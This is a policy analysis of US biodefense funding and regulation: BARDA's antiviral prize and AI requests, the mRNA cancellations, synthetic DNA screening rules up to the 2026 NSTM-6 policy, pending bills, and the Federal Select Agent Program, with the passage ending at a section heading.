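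According to a copy of the official prize page on the grant-listing service Granted AI, the judges assessed concept-stage entries on three criteria: the scientific case for the antiviral, the plan for getting it to human trials, and the team's ability to carry out that plan. Teams could support their case with computer predictions, but they got no points for using AI. Several AI companies advertised for partners on the prize's website. Some of the nine winners may well use AI in their laboratories, but no public evidence shows that any of them won because of it.

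Not favoring AI is a sensible way to run a drug competition. BARDA wants drugs, and a rule that favored AI would invite teams to add it for show. The next stage, Stage 1, could reward AI indirectly if AI makes discovery faster, because most awards will go to the first teams whose data meet the higher of two standards. The submission window should open in early 2027.

AI is itself the subject of a different BARDA project. On May 18, 2026, BARDA issued *AI-Enabled Discovery of Broad-Spectrum Small-Molecule Inhibitors for Filoviruses*, a request for information about using AI to find drugs against Ebola, Sudan and Marburg viruses. BARDA asked companies what data they train their models on, how they feed laboratory results back into them, and how accurate their past predictions have been. The answers would help it distinguish companies with working methods from those with only good presentations.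 BARDA has not yet committed any money to the project, and the request was market research that does not oblige it to fund anyone.

Scientists also need biosafety level 4 laboratories to work with these viruses. If AI suggests a hundred times as many promising compounds, the same few laboratories will still limit how quickly scientists can test them.

BARDA has already bought a diagnostic device that relies on AI. In 2023 it signed a Project BioShield contract worth up to about $150 million with Spectral MD, whose device uses machine learning on images of a burn to predict whether the skin will heal without surgery. The device would help after a nuclear explosion or a large fire, but not in an epidemic.

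### What 90 percent faster discovery would save

If AI speeds up drug discovery, the effect on the whole development timeline depends on how much of that timeline discovery takes up. In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published typical lengths for each stage of drug development in *How to improve R&D productivity*. The last column below assumes that AI cuts discovery time by 90 percent and changes nothing else.

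| Stage | Typical length (years) | With AI in discovery (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, through lead optimization | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| Safety tests before human trials | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Phase 1 trial | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Phase 2 trial | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Phase 3 trial | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **13.5** | **9.45** |

Discovery takes up a third of the timeline, so cutting it by 90 percent would save about four years, or 30 percent of the total. Even instant discovery would leave nine years. Halving all the other stages would save 4.5 years, more than AI saves in this example.

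The three phases of human trials take 6.5 years, so their share of the timeline would rise from 48 to 69 percent. AI can't speed them up much, because researchers have to wait for people to get better or worse and for side effects to appear. The SMART prize ends just before human trials, so by these figures, a drug that completed all four of the prize's stages would still be about eight years from launch.

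Developers can move much faster in an emergency, but speeding up discovery then matters even less. Moderna and government scientists settled on the design of their COVID-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genome became public in January 2020, helped by years of earlier research on coronaviruses. The FDA authorized the vaccine about 340 days later. Cutting those two days of design work by 90 percent would have saved less than 1 percent of that time. Most of the year went into testing the vaccine on tens of thousands of people while the company built up its production.

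Delivery takes time too. By the end of December 2020, states had received more than 12 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine but had given fewer than 3 million. The mpox vaccine was also slow to reach clinics in 2022. The 2027 budget proposals do little to address delivery. The House bill would take $237 million from the program that prepares hospitals for emergencies, and the President's request would eliminate it.

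AI could help more by reducing failures than by saving time. In the same Eli Lilly figures, only about 12 percent of drugs that enter human trials reach the market, and two-thirds of those that reach phase 2 fail there. If AI found compounds twice as likely to pass phase 2, a funder would need half as many candidates for each approved drug. BARDA would then be much more likely to end up with an approved drug, although no single drug would arrive sooner.

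### The end of the mRNA projects

An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, so the immune system learns to recognize the virus. Manufacturers can redesign one quickly because they only need to change the instructions and can keep most of the production process.

On August 5, 2025, HHS announced that BARDA would wind down its development of mRNA vaccines. The decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. HHS had already cancelled Moderna's $766 million contract in May.

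News reports usually described the August decision as the cancellation of 22 projects, but HHS's own list is more varied:

- It ended contracts with Emory University and the company Tiba Biotech.
- It removed the mRNA work from contracts with three other companies, including the vaccine maker Seqirus.
- It turned down or cancelled proposals that had not yet become contracts, including some from Pfizer and Sanofi Pasteur.
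- It restructured joint projects with the Pentagon that involved AstraZeneca, Moderna and others.

HHS let a few projects in their final stages finish, such as one at Arcturus, but said BARDA would start no new ones. It also told BARDA's investment partner to stop buying stakes in mRNA companies. The effect on future work may therefore be larger than the $500 million suggests.

HHS Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. gave two reasons. He said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He also wanted to move the money to "safer, broader vaccine platforms" that would keep working as viruses mutate. HHS gave whole-virus vaccines as an example.

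The first reason is partly true, because the protection that mRNA vaccines give against catching COVID-19 fades within months. But they protect much better against severe illness and death, which matters more in an emergency. According to AJMC's *RFK Jr Axes 500 Million in Funding for mRNA Vaccine Development*, the vaccine specialist Paul Offit called the decision "just wrong", and another, Peter Hotez, warned that companies might no longer be able to rely on the federal government to drive medical innovation.

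Kennedy's second reason is an even weaker argument against mRNA. A vaccine that worked against every variant would be better, but nobody has one for influenza or COVID-19. Until someone does, the best response to a changing virus is a vaccine that manufacturers can update. Bill Moss of the International Vaccine Access Center said that mRNA vaccines can be "adapted very quickly", as quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s Makary Backs mRNA Vaccines* (2026). By contrast, a manufacturer of a whole-virus vaccine usually has to grow large amounts of the new virus first.

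In early 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, gave a different explanation, saying that the government did believe in mRNA technology but that the companies had made more than $50 billion from it and "can fund their own research". This is hard to reconcile with Kennedy's claim that the vaccines don't work. Makary also overlooked why BARDA exists. The companies made that money because governments bought billions of doses in a pandemic, and past profits don't give them a reason to develop a vaccine that may never have a buyer.

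Later events support the critics on this point. Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said in January 2026 that the company didn't plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials, and blamed growing opposition to vaccines among US officials, according to Undark's *Under Trump, mRNA Skepticism Threatens a Promising Technology* (2026). The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccines, gave Moderna $54 million, about 7 percent of the value of the contract Moderna had lost in May. Drew Weissman, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on mRNA, told Undark that private money had helped a little with specific projects but was "very minor" overall.

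The FDA has added to the uncertainty, making it hard for investors to guess what it will accept in 2030. It refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, then agreed to a week later. In June its staff pointed out shortcomings in the data (Alvarado, *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine*, 2026), but its outside advisers unanimously supported the vaccine (BioPharma Dive, *Vaccine development*).

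BARDA is still pursuing some vaccine work. On August 17, 2026, it requested proposals for *Vaccine Medical Countermeasures for Pandemic Influenza Preparedness and Response* (2026). Emory, which lost a contract in the mRNA decision, won one of the antiviral prizes a year later. But BARDA's expertise did not protect its projects from a Secretary who disagreed with them. A company considering a ten-year project with BARDA has to allow for two or three changes of administration, even if the agency's total budget is stable.

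### Speeding up defense

Supporters of this spending call the approach defensive acceleration. They argue that people can't reliably stop dangerous knowledge from spreading, but can influence which technologies arrive first. If good vaccines, drugs and detectors exist before many people can design a pathogen, an attack will do less damage. This approach doesn't require knowing who the attackers are or persuading every country to regulate AI. Many of the same products would also help against natural epidemics, so the money wouldn't be wasted if no attack came.

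One objection is that attackers may benefit from the same tools. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that the advances that make biological innovation easier also make misuse easier. For example, in its request for information on filovirus drugs, BARDA asked companies how they would identify the ways a virus might become resistant to a drug, so that they could design around them. A model that predicts resistance well is valuable to a drug designer, but it would also interest someone who wanted a virus that the drug couldn't treat. Drug design should continue, but BARDA has reason to ask who else will have access to the models it pays for. Its request included detailed questions about patents and data but none about misuse.

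Buying countermeasures also doesn't make it harder for an attacker to obtain DNA and work in a laboratory, though a stockpile can reduce deaths in an attack. If an attacker is equally likely to choose any of ten equally deadly agents, a BARDA-funded drug that halves deaths from one of them reduces expected deaths by only 5 percent. The reduction is smaller if the attacker finds out about the drug and picks another agent. Screening DNA orders could make all ten harder to obtain.

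The timeline makes this worse, since developers release new AI models every few months and an ordinary drug takes about a decade to develop. I don't think these objections defeat the case for defense, but they affect which defenses are worth buying first. Broad-spectrum drugs and adaptable vaccines are better than a new product for each known agent. Respirators and air cleaning, which don't have to match the pathogen, may be better still because they would be of little use to an attacker.

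### OpenAI's program and the Pentagon's money

Teams that want to use AI for countermeasures now have a route other than BARDA. In May 2026, OpenAI started Rosalind Biodefense, a program based on GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model that it offers only to approved users. According to Buntz, the program has two tracks. In one, OpenAI pays for vetted outside developers to use the model to build defensive tools, such as those for screening or early outbreak detection. In the other, it gives selected US and allied government bodies access to the model for work such as planning outbreak responses and developing countermeasures.

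Among the organizations that have joined, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is combining the model with its supercomputers to design and evaluate countermeasures, and CEPI is using the model to speed up vaccine development, including for Bundibugyo. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use it to engineer enzymes for treatments and for studying biological threats. These are plans and early collaborations, and none has yet produced a countermeasure.

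Restricting the model to approved users partly addresses the concern about misuse, but it lets OpenAI decide who counts as a defender. Buntz notes that OpenAI was setting its own terms for government access a week after the President postponed an order on reviewing new models. The version the President signed in June may not cover a biology model like this one. The program mainly provides model access and technical support. A team that found a promising drug with GPT-Rosalind would still need someone to pay for trials, and for a disease without a commercial market, that would probably be BARDA.

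The other funding route is through the military. *USANCA's Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense* (Mauroni, September 2026) describes an agreement under which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) would pay the Pentagon's chemical and biological defense program to develop countermeasures for pandemic influenza and emerging diseases as well as weapons. Mauroni cites press reports that NIH first considered moving $1.9 billion and settled on $700 million. The $700 million is more than two-thirds of BARDA's 2024 budget.

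Mauroni is very critical of the agreement. He argues that the two departments already cooperate on countermeasures and that HHS has plenty of ways to study influenza without the Pentagon. He also expects Congress to resent the transfer of money it gave to a health agency, and he finds it suspicious that neither department announced the deal. He is guessing at the motives, and at least part of the deal has an innocent explanation, which is that the Pentagon has experience managing the development of products that few others will buy.

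But BARDA has that experience too, and it is a civilian agency. If more of this money moves to the Pentagon, researchers who want to work on defenses without working for the military will have fewer sources of funding, and other countries will have more reason to wonder what the research is for.

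## Screening of synthetic DNA orders, from HHS guidance to the 2026 national policy

Synthesis screening could stop an attack when someone tries to buy the DNA, whereas the drugs and vaccines that BARDA funds would help after someone had released a pathogen. HHS wrote the first federal guidance on screening in 2010 and led federal work on it for more than a decade. NSTM-6, the national policy of November 2026, made the rules much stricter for federally funded researchers and gave most of the technical work to NIST.

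### Why check the DNA

An AI model can design a virus but can't make its DNA, which most laboratories buy from specialized companies. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes these suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between biological know-how and the ability to use it.

Screening works the same way no matter which AI model or person designed the sequence. This is a big advantage because nobody can recall a biological model once a university group has put it online. Screening also requires very little of AI developers, since the DNA suppliers do the checking.

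Screening can't stop every attack, because someone who steals a natural sample doesn't need synthetic DNA. Someone who obtains the DNA must still do the kind of laboratory work that most of the novices in the 2025 trial failed at, so screening is one obstacle among several.

Concern about synthetic DNA orders predates today's AI models. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when scientists chemically synthesized poliovirus. In the mid-2000s, private groups wrote screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily. Epstein and colleagues describe US practice since then as a progression of reactive steps by government and industry.

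### What happens to an order

Suppose a university biologist orders a gene 1,500 letters long. She uploads the sequence, and the supplier's software compares it with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a possible sequence of concern, an employee examines the match. Many matches pose no danger, because harmless organisms share genes with their dangerous relatives.

The supplier also checks the customer. A vaccine researcher may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so the supplier often can't decide whether to fill an order from the sequence alone. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack explains that suppliers like his own company look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make a sequence of concern. The supplier can then fill the order, delay it while asking questions,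 or refuse it and tell the authorities.

Finally, the supplier keeps a record. Records do little to stop a first purchase, but investigators could search them after an attack. They would be especially useful for tracing an AI-designed virus that had no parent stock. NSTM-6 requires suppliers to keep records for at least eight years, which is also the federal time limit for prosecuting many terrorism offenses.

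Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity scholar at Johns Hopkins University, told KPBS (2019) that genes keep getting cheaper while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed, because a highly paid employee has to investigate anything close to a match. In a hypothetical case, a supplier fills 1,000 orders at $200 each, and 20 of them need a $300 review. The reviews cost $6,000, or 3 percent of sales. If the price of a gene falls to $50, the same reviews cost 12 percent of sales.

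A company that skips the reviews can therefore charge less. Gammack calls the voluntary arrangement "largely an honor system" and warns that a supplier who ignores it may win the order. In 2019, Gronvall proposed requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers who screen, which would make screening a commercial advantage. The government eventually chose this approach.

### Voluntary guidance from HHS

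In 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on research that people could misuse, recommended federal guidelines for screening orders of double-stranded DNA, according to JCVI, a genomics research institute. The HHS preparedness office that later became ASPR handled the work. It published a draft in November 2009 and received 22 responses during a 60-day comment period, according to HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010).

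The main technical dispute was over how to interpret the search results. HHS recommended a "best match" method, in which a supplier flags a stretch of DNA if its closest match in a database such as GenBank, the public archive of genetic sequences, belongs to a listed pathogen or toxin. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which the large suppliers had formed, instead had a person read the complete list of matches.

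The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* reports that HHS acknowledged the criticism of its best-match method but thought it would be difficult to write clear, consistent criteria for sending an order to a human reviewer. Using only the best match gives every supplier the same answer at little cost, but it can miss a worrying second-best match. A good reviewer would notice the second match, but two reviewers may disagree, and small companies may not be able to afford one.

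HHS replaced this guidance on October 13, 2023. HHS noted in the Federal Register (2023) that scientists could by then potentially make new organisms "using only genetic sequence data". The new guidance covered all synthetic DNA and RNA, not only double-stranded DNA, and applied to customers as well as suppliers. HHS also asked manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers to identify sequences of concern before a machine makes them and to verify who buys the machines. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* offers a companion guide with example scenarios and recommends that everyone involved keep records of transfers of sequences of concern.

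All of this was advice. HHS had no power to inspect or fine DNA suppliers, and a supplier that ignored both documents broke no federal screening rule.

### The 2024 framework and its long replacement

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI led to the first attempt to tie federal funding to the screening guidance. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on April 29, 2024. Under the framework, researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy from suppliers and manufacturers that followed its rules.

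Suppliers vouched for their own compliance. They could use any commercial, open-source or in-house screening software, and had to apply NIST standards only where they existed, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). They checked each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. A stricter version of the rules was due on October 13, 2026.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research, on May 5, 2025. It gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework. According to an FAQ from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the order kept the link to federal funding and called for penalties and for steps to reach researchers without federal money.

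The 90 days ended in August 2025 without a replacement, and for the next 15 months it was unclear which rules applied. ChinaTalk writes that the administration "nixed" the Biden framework, but the Johns Hopkins FAQ notes that the order did not explicitly rescind it. On October 2, 2026, a lawyer was still preparing suppliers for the stricter version of the framework due that month, even though the government had promised to replace it.

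The table compares the successive rules. It includes Executive Order 14292 because the order set the aims of the 2026 policy, though it contained no screening standard.

| Rule | What it covers | Minimum length | Who checks the screening | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHS guidance, 2010 | Double-stranded DNA | 200 base pairs | The supplier | None |
| HHS guidance, 2023 | All synthetic DNA and RNA; benchtop machines | 200 nucleotides, moving to 50 by October 2026 | The supplier | None |
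| White House framework, 2024 | Purchases with federal life-science funding, including benchtop machines | 200 nucleotides, moving to 50 in October 2026 | The supplier, by self-attestation | A funding condition with little enforcement |
| Executive Order 14292, 2025 | Federally funded purchases, with steps to reach others | Left to the replacement | Left to the replacement | Called for enforcement |
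| NSTM-6, 2026 | Purchases by recipients of federal life-science funding, including benchtop machines | 50 nucleotides | NIST | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility, False Claims Act liability |

### From resemblance to function

The stricter rules due in October 2026 would have changed both what suppliers look for and how short a sequence they check. Previously, suppliers mostly checked whether a sequence resembled part of a listed pathogen or toxin, using a list drawn largely from existing controls such as the select-agent regulations. Under the new rules, they would also have had to assess whether the sequence would help cause harm, whatever organism it came from.

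Before AI design tools were as capable as they are now, HHS (2023) wrote that screening should expand to every sequence that experts recognize as contributing to disease or toxicity, once good information and methods existed. It also wanted suppliers to be able to detect sequences that were designed to evade the lists or had no best match to anything in GenBank.

AI has made a long-term goal for DNA screening urgent. A protein's function depends mostly on its shape, and quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes. Evolution has produced many such pairs, and AI design models can generate more. Screening software that looks for similar sequences may find only a weak match between them. In computer-based tests published in *Science* in October 2025, some AI-redesigned protein sequences evaded screening software, and the software's makers shipped fixes before the paper appeared, according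 to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

Nobody showed that those designs would have been dangerous, and the quick repair is encouraging. But a supplier that updates its software once a year could be months behind on such repairs.

A DNA sequence's function is much harder to judge than its resemblance to other sequences. Scientists don't know what many genes do, and a gene that helps one microbe cause disease may be harmless in another. A broad definition of danger would also create the same base-rate problem that BioWatch had, and each false flag would need an expensive review.

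Suppliers wanted the government to tell them how to make these judgments. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised. NSTM-6 came out 23 days after the deadline. It makes NIST responsible for maintaining the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, so suppliers no longer have to work out their own definitions.

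That shifts the problem from suppliers to NIST, which will have to decide how much to publish. If the list is open, suppliers, scientists and software companies could find mistakes in it. But a program that accurately scores how harmful a sequence would be could also help someone design a harmful sequence.

### What the 2026 policy requires

Certified companies are "Adherent Suppliers" under NSTM-6. The duty to buy from them covers benchtop synthesizers as well as DNA and RNA, and extends to anyone who gets federal life-science funding through another recipient. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, manufacturers, resellers and other vendors can meet the requirements individually or jointly, so a small company can rely on a partner for part of the work.

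Suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a NIST-verified screener, which runs the sequence check and may be a separate company. Separating the two roles makes testing easier because NIST can examine a limited number of screening systems instead of every supplier's private software. NIST will also red-team screeners and suppliers.

Suppliers must also verify their customers. The 2024 framework already asked them to report suspicious orders. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, under the new policy verified screeners will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns that they can't resolve. Central reporting can reveal when a buyer turned away by one supplier tries others, which nobody can see if each company keeps its refusals in its own files.

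A laboratory with a benchtop synthesizer can make DNA itself, so there is no shipment for a supplier to withhold. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. NSTM-6 also covers their use, requiring new machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorized. A laboratory can run these new machines offline only to a limited extent and under conditions that NIST has verified.

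The penalties fall mainly on researchers and their institutions. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have good reason to control purchasing centrally instead of letting each laboratory choose a supplier.

NSTM-6 also ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. The act applies to people who knowingly or recklessly make false claims for federal money, not to those who make honest mistakes, and courts can award three times the government's loss. If a court treated a university's entire $2 million grant as the loss, the university could owe $6 million plus penalties. The act also lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. A technician who knew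 that a laboratory was buying from unapproved suppliers could therefore sue, which gives the policy some enforcement without a large staff of inspectors.

The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, with the last deadline around October 11, 2027. NIST has to write standards before it can verify screeners, suppliers need verified screeners to qualify, and universities need enough qualified suppliers to comply. If NIST is late, the government will have to extend the deadline or leave researchers with few places to buy DNA.

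### Split orders, private buyers and older machines

Drew Endy of Stanford University, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Gronvall gave *Science* their views on the new policy, and 王 (2026) summarized them for Chinese readers in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. All three saw value in screening. Endy thought the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, and Esvelt expected the policy to make DNA harder to misuse.

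Esvelt's main technical worry is split orders, in which a buyer divides a dangerous sequence among suppliers so that none of them sees enough to recognize it. Lowering the screening minimum from 200 nucleotides to 50 narrows this gap considerably but doesn't close it. Reports to the FBI help only if at least one part of the order looks suspicious. To catch the rest, someone would have to compare orders across companies, which would mean pooling information that customers regard as trade secrets.

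Private buyers are the largest gap in coverage. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will find it simpler to screen everyone, and many probably will, because a company that serves universities has to build the system anyway. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that suppliers are not required to do this, and that one with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost. The policy is meant to encourage screening of all orders, but it includes no way to enforce this. Executive Order 14292 called for action on researchers without federal funding, so NSTM-6 does only part of what the President asked for.

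Gronvall is concerned about the benchtop machines that laboratories already own, because the new requirements apply only to new ones. The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but doesn't require it. Machines can stay in use for years, so this gap will shrink slowly. She also notes that the policy doesn't apply outside the United States and that scientists can alter a pathogen in many ways without ordering its DNA from scratch.

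Hopkins argues that requiring suppliers to screen orders as a condition of selling in the United States could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. This incentive would be weakest for suppliers that sell only within one country that has no screening rules. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives. China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk, which wants screening on the agenda of US–China talks on AI.

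Endy is concerned about NIST's workload. NIST must do a great deal in less than a year with no assurance of funding, and the policy makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding". A House bill, H.R. 3029, would authorize $5 million a year from fiscal 2026 to 2030 for a NIST consortium on screening tools and standards, according to the text on congress.wiki. The bill predates NSTM-6, so its sponsors did not have the new duties in mind. The money would come from funds authorized for NIST's existing laboratory work, and Congress would still have to appropriate it.

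The workload is probably the most urgent of these problems, because without money for NIST there may be no verified screeners for the system to use. Split orders and old machines are less urgent, since they let some determined buyers get around a system that otherwise works. Universities have a smaller workload problem, as Esvelt expects the policy to create a lot of extra work for their biosafety officers.

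Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) give a useful standard for judging progress in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. Their organization, the biosecurity group Sentinel Bio, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to recognize sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, meeting both targets exactly would still leave 28 percent of suppliers that don't screen or that fail the test. The group also wants policies and disclosures to preserve some uncertainty about which suppliers would let a bad actor's order through. It wants DNA to remain cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers.

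Universities need a public register of approved suppliers to know where they may buy, but such a register is hard to reconcile with the first of those wishes because anyone can see which companies are missing from it. Only a law that covers every supplier would remove the problem.

### The open letter and two bills

Late on June 3, 2026, AI executives, scientists and DNA manufacturers published an open letter calling for such a law, according to GEN's *Open Letter*. They wanted it to mandate recordkeeping as well as screening.

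The AI executives drew most of the attention, but the rule they asked for would mostly apply to other companies. The signatures of DNA manufacturers are better evidence that the industry could accept the rule, since manufacturers would pay for the checks. They also have a commercial interest in it, because a rule that responsible firms already follow would mainly raise costs for their cheaper rivals. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, as a risk.

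Two bipartisan bills would extend screening beyond federal grantees. The Senate bill, S. 3741, is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The House bill, H.R. 10197, is presumably the one from Republican August Pfluger and Democrat Chrissy Houlahan that ChinaTalk describes as narrower.

| | S. 3741 | H.R. 10197 |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber | Senate | House |
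| Breadth | Screening, plus a wider reform of biosecurity oversight | Narrower, if it is the Pfluger–Houlahan bill |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative's view | Has strengths to keep in a combined bill | Has strengths to keep in a combined bill |

Many of S. 3741's broader provisions concern how the government organizes its own work. Mondaq reports that the bill would create a "sandbox" at NIST for testing biosecurity tools and more flexible rules. After the review of federal biosecurity authorities, the executive branch would have to start carrying out the resulting plan as far as existing law allowed. These provisions could fix problems beyond DNA screening, but they also give committees and agencies more to argue about, which usually makes a bill harder to pass.

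S. 3741 would also enforce the rules with fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organizations, according to Fleetwood's post *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*. The post is a polemic against the bill, and it objects that the government would gain control over the sequences that vaccine makers need in a pandemic. The objection is partly reasonable, because slow approval could delay a vaccine. But vaccine developers already buy from suppliers that screen, and a rule could let suppliers clear known customers in advance.

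The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants a combined bill to cover every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, whoever the customer is. The bill would require the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years, twice as often as NSTM-6 requires. The group also wants NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors would then have to introduce the combined bill in the new Congress.

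California's Assembly Bill 1864 would set similar requirements within the state. Gammack praises the effort but prefers a national law, because a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

### What moved to NIST and what HHS keeps

HHS lost the technical lead gradually. Executive Order 14110 gave parts of the work to NIST and DHS, while OSTP wrote the framework. NIST had its own program, *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, before NSTM-6 came out. The 2026 policy then put standards and testing in one agency.

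| Task | Earlier arrangement | Under NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the screening standard | HHS guidance, then the OSTP framework | NIST |
| Defining sequences of concern | Suppliers, following federal guidance | NIST |
| Testing screening systems | Stress tests assigned to DHS | NIST |
| Receiving reports of suspicious orders | Federal authorities, from suppliers | Federal authorities such as the FBI, from screeners and suppliers |
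| Keeping a public list of approved suppliers | Suppliers attested for themselves | HHS, with the Department of Agriculture |
| Penalizing buyers | Funding agencies, with few tools | Funding agencies, with stated penalties |

NIST is a sensible choice for this work because it specializes in testing measurement methods, and CAISI already evaluates models from the companies whose products might be used to design the sequences. But NIST has less experience with dangerous pathogens than HHS or NBACC, and it will need their specialists to judge which functions are harmful. It also can't punish anyone under NSTM-6. It can refuse to verify a screener, but the agencies that award the grants are responsible for acting against a university.

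S. 3741 would complete HHS's move from leading policy on DNA synthesis screening to advising on it. According to the passages Fleetwood quotes, the bill's rules would replace voluntary federal guidelines, and the Commerce Secretary would decide which sequences are of concern after consulting other departments.

Although HHS loses the technical work, for now it will still maintain the public list of Adherent Suppliers with the Department of Agriculture. How much power this gives HHS depends on whether it can remove a supplier on its own judgment or only record what NIST and the suppliers report. Parts of its 2023 guidance will also remain, since NSTM-6 supersedes only the relevant portions once it is fully in force.

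HHS's greatest influence comes through the National Institutes of Health, the largest federal funder of life-science research. NIH grant officers will apply the new conditions to thousands of laboratories, and whether universities take the penalties seriously will depend largely on how willing those officers are to suspend a grant. NIST is the right contact for a company with a better way to recognize AI-designed sequences, but questions about whether laboratories are following the rules will still have to go to HHS.

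## The Federal Select Agent Program as a model for regulating biological AI

The new screening policy relies on grant conditions, but the Federal Select Agent Program applies to everyone, regardless of who funds their work. HHS, through the CDC, runs the program jointly with the Department of Agriculture (USDA). The program licenses laboratories to hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, and anyone who knowingly keeps live anthrax bacteria without registering can go to prison.

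The program already ranks agents by danger, vets users, conducts inspections and requires incident reports, so it is a natural template for regulating biological AI models. Some of these parts would work for software, but the system as a whole depends on pathogens being physical things that someone has to store.

### How the rules grew

In 1995 an Ohio man named Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection. Prosecutors had to charge him with fraud, because having the bacteria was legal. In the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, Congress told HHS to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. The law did not cover possession, so a laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped it didn't have to tell the government.

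When the anthrax letters arrived in 2001, investigators had no complete list of laboratories that held the bacteria. The USA PATRIOT Act of that year barred certain people from handling listed agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 extended the rules to possession and use, and gave USDA similar powers over animal and plant diseases. The CDC published its new rules in the Federal Register that December.

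The CDC regulates agents that threaten people, and USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service regulates those that threaten livestock or crops. They share responsibility for agents that threaten both people and animals, such as the anthrax bacterium and Nipah virus. The program's list had just under 70 entries at the end of 2024, of which 14 were in Tier 1, the group with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. Tier 1 includes the Ebola and smallpox viruses.

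Officials review the select agent list every two years. According to a notice in the Federal Register, the CDC's criteria include how well an agent spreads through the air, whether treatments exist, and how easily someone could produce it or alter its genes.

### What a registered laboratory has to do

A laboratory applies by naming the agents it wants, the rooms and people involved, and the work it plans. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate, which the laboratory typically has to renew every three years. Some later inspections are unannounced.

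The FBI checks everyone who will have access to select agents. The check is an electronic search for legal bars, such as a serious criminal conviction or unlawful presence in the country, and reveals little about a person's intentions. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must also assess their own staff's suitability and keep monitoring it.

A laboratory needs approval before it sends an agent, and the recipient must be registered. Laboratories must immediately report any theft, loss or release. A few "restricted experiments" also need approval in advance, such as making a listed agent resistant to a drug in a way that could compromise control of the disease.

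The figures below come from the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, the newest one listed in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* as of July 2026.

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered entities | 230 |
| Entities registered for Tier 1 agents | 119 |
| People approved for access | 8,902 |
| People refused after an FBI check | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Approved transfers | 231 |
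| Thefts | 0 |
| Losses | 9 |
| Releases | 273 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

None of the releases made anyone ill, and the count includes needlesticks and spills outside a safety cabinet. Of the 273 reports, 190 came from unregistered laboratories, such as clinical ones that found an agent in a patient's sample. Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping errors, and the laboratory recovered the missing material in the ninth.

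Officials can ask a laboratory for a corrective plan, suspend or revoke its registration, or refer it for a fine. The 2002 law allows civil fines of up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organization, before adjustment for inflation. Unregistered possession can lead to five years in prison. Texas A&M University paid $1 million in 2008 after failing to report a worker's infection and other exposures. In 2024 the program referred one entity for a possible fine, and the published figures are consistent with either good compliance or lenient enforcement.

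### Live anthrax in the mail

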